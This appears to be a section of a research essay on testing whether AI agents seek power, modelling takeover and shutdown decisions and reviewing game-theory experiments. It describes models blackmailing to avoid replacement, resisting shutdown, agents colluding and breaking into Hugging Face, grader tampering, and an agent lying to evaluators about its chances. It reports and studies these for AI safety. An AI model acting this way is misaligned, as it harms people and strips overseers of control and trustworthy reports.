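| Shutdown risk | Break-even chance of success with γ = 0.99 and C = 40 | Break-even chance of success with γ = 0.947 and C = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 91% |
| 5% | 57% | 57% |
| 20% | 45% | 25% |

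This is the ambiguity that Abbring and Daljord found, applied to our setting. A third measurement, at a risk of 20%, resolves it. The experimenter can then predict the break-even point at a fourth risk, which tests the model instead of just fitting it.

The method assumes that the agent notices the change in risk and that nothing else changes with it. If the agent worked less productively when shutdown was likely, or took the higher risk as a sign that its operators were hostile, C or the reward would change along with p.

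### What the agent believes about its opponents

An agent can be wrong about its shutdown risk as well as about its chance of success. With γ = 0.99 and a takeover that has a 90% chance of success and no extra cost, an agent that thinks it will never be shut down values restraint at 100 and the attempt at 89, so it holds back. If it thinks the risk is 1% per step, it values restraint at only 50 and attempts the takeover. Neither choice depends on the true risk. Operators who did not intend to shut an agent down could still provoke an attempt by letting it believe they might.

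Reversibility works the same way. With γ = 0.5, the AI system that could seize its data centres did so if it could undo a bad seizure at a loss of 1, and waited if it couldn't undo one. If it wrongly expects people to take it back on good terms, it seizes the data centres and learns only afterwards that the loss is 8.

A specification should therefore record the agent's estimates as well as the facts, and those estimates need a source other than the choice they are meant to explain. One could ask the agent to forecast the results of security tests on other systems, check its forecasts against the actual results, and then ask it about its own situation. Evidence of whether it had read the monitoring code would also help.

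Asking the agent is unreliable because its answer is also behaviour. Suppose the agent with the 1% risk believes its chance of success is 90%, and knows that the operators will remove the opportunity if it says so. The takeover is worth about 39 steps' reward more to it than restraint. Suppose it also gets a bonus for accuracy that shrinks with the square of its error. If it answers 30% to keep the opportunity, it expects to lose only 0.36 of the full bonus, so the bonus would have to be worth more than about 108 steps' reward for honesty to be the better choice. The same agent would have a reason to seem impatient in a questionnaire about money.

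To lie in this way, the agent must understand what the question is for. That is harder when the question is less direct, or when it is asked before the agent has any opportunity that it could lose. Evidence from inside the model might eventually avoid the problem, if researchers can show that the agent acts on what they read there.

### Can anyone predict a more intelligent agent?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raise the broader objection that the actions of systems more intelligent than us may be impossible to predict. They first discuss a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that no single algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. The proof relies on the halting problem, the result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum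 point out that a parallel proof shows no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, and people still build reliable calculators.

Their own argument assumes that no intelligent system can be certain of what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a simple algorithm could predict with certainty whether a system's decisions would be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and know its decision in advance. They conclude that no such algorithm exists.

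They concede that this doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions. People make those about themselves all the time, and can be fairly sure, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. A specification needs only this weaker kind of prediction, such as the share of agents that will take over.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply first that when the stakes are this high, a probabilistic prediction should come with a provable margin of error. It is reasonable to ask this of someone who wants to release a powerful system, but we can test a thesis without it. Their second reply uses the good regulator theorem. They take it to imply that anything that controls a system well must have the same structure as that system, so a good enough predictor would be as complex and as dangerous as the AI. But forecasting one choice is much less demanding than controlling a system. Someone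 who barely knows the rules of chess can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner.

That forecast works because we know what the grandmaster wants. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum anticipate this and answer that we don't know what a trained AI wants, and that finding out already requires predicting what it will do. This objection is better than the one about intelligence, and it also applies to simple systems. But the problem is less circular than they suggest, because an experimenter can estimate an agent's goals and patience from some of its choices and use those estimates to predict its other choices.

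Greater intelligence does make an agent's options harder to predict. If we know an agent's goals and beliefs, greater intelligence should make it more reliable at picking the better of two options, but it will also think of options that we haven't. Suppose an agent will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is at least 52%, and we predict restraint because the best path we know of has a 30% chance. Our prediction will be wrong if the agent finds even one path with a 60% chance.

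## What have tests with stated horizons and opponents found?

An experimenter can rule out unforeseen options by giving people only two choices, and can set their horizon instead of guessing it. Economists do both with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The folk theorem example, in which an AI could keep to its share or grab extra, had payoffs of this kind. Cooperation in these games is therefore a small-scale form of restraint, although defecting doesn't give anyone lasting control.

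### Students and a four-sided die

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 students in Los Angeles play this game for money. In half of the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the pairs played on. The chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, everyone knew that the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds, which are the average lengths those chances produce. No two students played more than one game together.

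The probability of another round, set by the die, served as the discount factor. The rounds followed each other quickly and the students collected their money at the end, so their own impatience hardly mattered and Dal Bó didn't have to infer a horizon from their choices.

By backward induction, a known last round should remove the reason to cooperate, while a random end shouldn't. The table shows how often students cooperated once they had played a few games.

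| | Random end | Known end |
|---|---|---|
| First round, average length two | 31% | 13% |
| First round, average length four | 46% | 35% |
| Fourth round, average length four | 35% | 11% |

The theory correctly predicts the direction of the differences but not the levels of cooperation. Strict backward induction implies that no one cooperates in a game with a known end, but a third of the students cooperated in the first of four rounds. They moved closer to the prediction with practice, as cooperation in the four-round games fell from 32% in the first game to 21% in the tenth.

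Dal Bó also tested a break-even value. In the first version of the game, players got 65 points each for mutual cooperation, 35 each for mutual defection, and 100 for defecting on a cooperator. In the second, mutual cooperation gave each player 75 and mutual defection 45. The formula for Thompson's superintelligence applies here, with defecting in place of grabbing. It gives a break-even discount factor of (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or 0.54, for the first version and (100 − 75)/(100 − 45), or 0.45, for the second.

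A continuation chance of 1/2 lies between the two, so lasting cooperation should be possible only in the second version. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first version and 19% in the second. When there was no chance of another round, mutual cooperation was slightly less common in the second version than in the first, so the second version's payoffs alone didn't make people more cooperative.

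Another prediction had less support. At the same continuation chance, rounds in which only one player cooperated should have been more common in the first version than in the second. They made up 29% of rounds in the first and 26% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to random variation.

Because Dal Bó had fixed the horizon and the payoffs, these predictions could have failed, and the results did not clearly support one of them. He did not control how much the students cared about fairness or what they expected of their partners. The experiment can count against a theory of when people hold back, but not against instrumental convergence, since it didn't compare people with different final goals.

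### How well the patience threshold predicts

A single experiment's result might depend on its particular payoffs or students. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation chance. They compared games with a continuation chance above the break-even value to games with one below it. The table gives the share of people who cooperated in the first round.

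| Continuation chance | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below break-even | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Above break-even | 51% | 49% | 53% |

The gap doubled between the first game and the seventh, mainly because people stopped cooperating in games where cooperation couldn't last. The same two economists had seen this in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), where each person played between 23 and 77 games. (Fewer than half of the people in the pooled data reached a fifteenth game, so the last column describes a somewhat different group.)

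Experience also changes how much people respond to the horizon. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that, with the payoffs from a 1978 experiment, raising the continuation chance from about 10% to about 90% would increase cooperation by about 14 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth. The original experiment, in which people played only one game at each continuation chance, found a rise of about 17 points. Testing the theory only on beginners would therefore make the horizon's effect look small.

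Even with experience, about half of the people above the break-even value defected. The theory allows this, because permanent defection is always an equilibrium too. But the result contradicts the prediction that patient players will cooperate whenever they can sustain it, which Dal Bó and Fréchette describe as a common assumption in economics.

The break-even value leaves out what a cooperator loses if the partner defects, and even a patient player may defect out of fear of that loss. To measure this risk, Dal Bó and Fréchette suppose that the partner will either cooperate until someone defects or defect from the start. They then calculate how likely the cooperative partner must be before cooperating gives the higher expected payoff. The table applies their formula to three of the games they discuss.

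| Continuation chance | Break-even value | Confidence needed in the partner | Cooperation among experienced players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 0.25 | 5% | very common |
| 0.875 | 0.33 | 35% | much less common |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 80% | rare |

The three games differ in how much confidence people needed in their partners. In the pooled data, cooperation was common only where they needed very little. From the break-even value alone, we would expect similar behaviour in all three games, since all are well above it.

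The published version of the survey (2018) offers this as an empirical solution to the problem of multiple equilibria. The earlier example had an AI that might grab always, half the time or never, with a discount factor of 0.9 and payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. For those values, the same formula gives a required confidence of about 6%, so we should expect people and AIs to cooperate if they behaved like experienced students. That is a large assumption, and because the rule comes from the data it summarises, we need new tests to learn how well it applies to other players.

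### Language models in the same game

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, gave language models a prisoner's dilemma with those payoffs. The models played against each other and against ten fixed strategies, such as Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Each tournament had five phases. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase, and those that scored badly could die out. Over seven tournaments, the models made almost 32,000 decisions.

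Before each move, the model received an instruction to maximise its total score, along with the payoffs, the match history and the chance that the match would end after each round. That chance was 10%, 25% or 75%. The break-even discount factor for these payoffs is 0.5, so the model should be able to gain from lasting cooperation when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

The table compares always cooperating with always defecting, against an opponent that defects forever once it has been defected on. It does not account for the 30-round cap on matches, which few reached. The last two columns give the share of moves on which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated, across all opponents.

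| Chance that the match ends | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour changed greatly, in the predicted direction. It switched somewhere between a 25% and a 75% chance of the match ending, a range that includes the break-even value of 50%. There were no trials between those two values, so we can't tell how close to 50% the switch came. A rule such as "defect if the match will probably end now" would have produced much the same results.

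GPT-4o mini hardly responded to the horizon. It even cooperated more when the matches became very short, and the Gemini copies and other defectors eliminated it from the tournament by the third phase. The increase may mean little, because most matches in that tournament lasted a single round, so a model that opens by cooperating and retaliates later had few chances to retaliate. But the model clearly failed to switch to defection, which counts against the claim that it was maximising its score, as the prompt instructed.

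The behaviour of these two models resembles what two of the accounts in the table of adverse results describe. Gemini did roughly what a specified maximiser would do, while GPT-4o mini looks like an agent with a strong trained aversion to taking advantage of others. Both models showed almost identical restraint when the ending chance was 10%, so either account could have explained both models if that had been the only condition tested.

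An older Gemini model fits less well. It cooperated on 63% of its moves when each round had a 10% chance of being the last, and on 47% when the chance was 25%, although cooperation could earn more points than defection at both. In a run at 25% against a forgiving version of Tit for Tat, a Gemini model's stated reason for defecting was that the match might end soon. If the model had also defected in the previous round, returning to cooperation would have been worth about 9.3 points, and defecting to the end only about 5.6. The model wasn't told which strategy it faced, so the mistake wasn't purely a miscalculation, but a prediction from the true horizon and opponent would have failed.

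Payne and Alloui-Cros also changed the opponents while keeping the chance of the game ending at 10%. In a tournament with models from three companies, one strategy that tries to infer its opponent's type, and one that moves at random, Gemini's cooperation rate rose to 93% and GPT-4o mini's to 96%. They take this as a sign that Gemini adapts to opponents that can reciprocate and punish. However, a player that retaliates would also cooperate more, without changing its strategy, if its opponents defected less.

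Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their main tournaments only once, and later phases depended on earlier ones, so the thousands of moves aren't independent tests. They argue that the models couldn't have relied on memorised answers, because the chance of a match ending and the mixture of opponents made the best strategy hard to look up. That is plausible for the longer matches. It is less plausible for matches that will probably end after one round, where defecting is standard textbook advice and where Gemini's most striking result occurred.

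The study set the horizon exactly and the opposition partly. It did not vary reversibility, and it assigned every model the same goal. The study could identify a model that doesn't respond to its horizon as a maximiser should, and GPT-4o mini was one. It provides little evidence about power, because an opponent can still retaliate in the round after a defection.

### Threats of replacement

Other experiments come closer to testing power-seeking by giving a model a reason to resist the people in charge of it. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which models deliberately choose harmful actions, as a disloyal employee might. The study varied whether a model faced replacement and whether its goal conflicted with that of the company deploying it.

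*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of an account in which Anthropic reports that models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to blackmail people, leak company secrets or take other harmful actions when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. Anthropic attributes this to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion. It also says it knew of no such cases in real use at the time.

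The predictions of instrumental convergence depend on the combination of threat and conflict. Suppose a model has a discount factor of 0.99 and no aversion to blackmail, which has a 50% chance of working. If the attempt fails, people replace the model or switch it off. The table applies the earlier formulas to four cases. In the last case, the company's new policy halves what the model can achieve.

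| Situation | Value of restraint | Value of blackmail | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement, no conflict | 100 | 49.5 | holds back |
| Replacement by a model that pursues the same goal equally well | 100 | 99 | holds back |
| Replacement by a model that does nothing for the goal | 1 | 49.5 | blackmails |
| No replacement, but a conflicting company policy | 50 | 49.5 | too close to call |

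The second row is the most informative because a model that wants its goal achieved has almost no reason to resist a successor that will achieve it. Blackmail in that case would count against the claim that the model values its survival only as a means to its goal. It would fit a model that values survival for its own sake, or one that imitates stories about machines that fight back.

Anthropic's general finding of "at least some willingness" is too broad to test the thesis, because it is true whether a model blackmails someone in 1% of runs or in 90%. A test needs the rate in each combination of conditions and a prediction for each.

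The experimenters set the threat and the conflict, but no one specified the models' patience, their estimates of whether blackmail would work, or their dislike of it. In the third row, a model that refused to blackmail anyone could have been impatient, doubted that blackmail would work, or disliked it enough to outweigh 48.5 steps' reward.

Anthropic points out that its blackmail scenarios only gave models a chance to prevent something imminent, and suggests that models might also act against a more distant threat. The formulas predict that if people will replace the model on a fixed date and blackmail always has the same chance of working, the model will wait until the last moment. Trying now is worth 49.5, while collecting one more reward and trying at the next step is worth 1 + 0.99 × 49.5, or 50.0.

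An experimenter could therefore tell models that they would be replaced in one step or in fifty, and that their chances wouldn't change in the meantime. If most models resorted to blackmail early, that would count against this specification. If models waited in the long version and acted at the end, the claim that they had been biding their time would have passed a test, which such claims rarely do.

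### Shutdown notices and unclear instructions

In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI agents, ran a simpler test. As Thorstad describes it, they gave models a series of questions and, partway through, warned them that asking for the next question would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

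They concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be hard to remove. Thorstad accepts that some current systems seem to resist in some situations, but thinks most of the results for twelve of the models could equally well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

An experiment like this fixes the shutdown risk at close to 100% and makes the timing clear, but it doesn't fix the model's goal. A model that cared only about answering questions would gain nothing by complying, so it would have reason to resist even if that gave it only a small chance of continuing. Widespread compliance is therefore strong evidence that the models weren't pursuing that goal alone. It isn't evidence that staying on was useless to them, because many would also have wanted to follow instructions.

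If a test counts only models that go on to answer more questions as resisting shutdown, it can't distinguish a model that tries to resist and fails from one that accepts shutdown. The resistance rate then depends on both the agent's choice and its chance of success, which a specification has to keep separate.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explain much of the effect. If someone tells a model to finish a set of questions and also to allow a shutdown, without saying which matters more, the model may continue because it interprets the request as putting the questions first. If so, resistance should fall sharply once the instructions say plainly that shutdown comes first, whereas a model with a strong independent drive to keep running should still resist.

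Changing the wording while keeping the threat the same is a good way to separate the two explanations. But a fall in resistance wouldn't show that staying on had no instrumental value for the model. Suppose a model assigns a value of 1 to each remaining question, 3 to obeying an unclear shutdown instruction and 10 to obeying a clear one. With seven questions left and resistance sure to work, staying on is worth 7 in both cases, so the model resists the unclear instruction and obeys the clear one.

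The same model would disobey even the clear instruction if it had more than ten questions left. An experimenter could estimate the strength of its obedience from short tasks, predict how many remaining questions would outweigh it, and test that prediction. If the model still complied with a hundred questions left, either the instrumental motive would be much weaker than predicted or larger rewards couldn't outweigh its obedience.

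Thorstad also asks whether evidence that some systems resist today can support the stronger claim that future systems will resist when doing so would cause an existential catastrophe. Finishing a quiz harms nobody, so we can infer little from a model's behaviour there about whether it would take an action to which it may be far more averse. To extend the result to harmful actions, experimenters would have to vary the harm as well as the reward, and show that the model kept resisting as the harm grew.

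### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Events outside an experiment can tell us less about the thesis even when they are much more dramatic. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specific weakness and submit a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof.

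OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine what had happened. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

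A defender of instrumental convergence can cite much of this as support. The agents were told to solve a narrow technical problem, and they went after passwords, internet access and control of other people's servers, all of which are useful for many other goals. Anyone who had predicted that such agents would always stay within their task was wrong. But nobody had recorded the agents' situation or goals in advance.

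The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR later concluded that they seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked. Both motives fit the break-in, so a defender of instrumental convergence could have called either one the final goal and access to Hugging Face the means.

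A prediction based on the facts about the opposition would have been wrong. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct flags without using the intended weakness, but they believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for this. METR understands that OpenAI had built no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting those flags. Someone predicting their behaviour from how the scorer actually worked would have expected them to submit the flags and stop.

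The agents' horizons are also unclear. Some had budgets large enough to run for many days and others had little left, but OpenAI removed most of the figures from the published account. An agent near the end of its run usually has less to gain from new resources, as the chess machine did near its last game. Yet in several cases, other agents persuaded one with little budget left to run experiments that could ruin its own task and help the rest. This contradicts the prediction for an agent that wants only its own score but fits an agent that wants the group to succeed, and we can choose between those goals after seeing what happened.

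Reversibility can also be used to explain different behaviours after the fact. The agents thought that just seeing a flag obtained by the shortcut would permanently spoil their own chances. Some warned newcomers not to look at it, which fits an agent that wants to keep its options open. Agents that thought their chances were already spoiled sometimes took risks for the others, which fits an agent with little left to lose. Both explanations are reasonable, but nobody had to commit to them before the behaviour was known, when they could still have turned out wrong.

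Even the share of agents that joined depends on which ones we count:

- Of 533 agents already active on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.
- Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board at some point, about 58% took part.
- OpenAI had started tens of thousands of ExploitGym runs, so the share of all those agents was below 7%.

A defender of the thesis could choose the highest figure and a critic the lowest. The lowest understates support for the thesis if most of the other agents never found the board or could solve their tasks properly, while the highest overstates it if the agents that found the board were unusually inclined to look for ways to cheat. The right group of agents to count depends on the opportunities each agent had, which a specification would have stated.

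The 700 are also not 700 separate tests. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the agents had similar tasks and urged each other on. METR reports that a researcher said OpenAI had trained the agents to work together in some settings, which could explain why they accepted assignments from other agents. If so, the result is better evidence about one training process than about which actions serve most goals.

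People also hear about an incident because it happened. If a company runs 1,000 evaluations and each has a 0.5% chance of producing an incident like this, the chance of at least one is over 99%. An incident would also be practically certain if the chance per evaluation were 50%, so learning that one occurred tells us almost nothing about whether the behaviour is rare or common. A single evaluation in which the agents behave well is likewise weak evidence that the behaviour is rare.

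One small episode resembles a prediction about restraint, because the agent recorded the odds before it chose and then acted on them. It had prepared a way to tamper with the grading, and estimated that tampering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin the task in more than 20%. It removed its preparations minutes before it handed in its work. But the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to find interesting passages in about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they warn that these AI agents made mistakes and may have described what they read too charitably. We don't know how many agents estimated similar odds and tampered anyway.

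METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A test of the thesis would need to answer both questions, but OpenAI has since deactivated the internal model and restricted researchers' access to it.

METR has called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst ones. A motive reconstructed this way can at least yield a prediction for the next test. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, so experimenters could give it similar but solvable tasks in a sealed simulation. They could describe the scorer to it in full, including a real check on how it obtained its flag. Agents like these should then stop trying to break into outside systems if they do it for clues about the scorer, but should still try if they do it to get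 the solutions.
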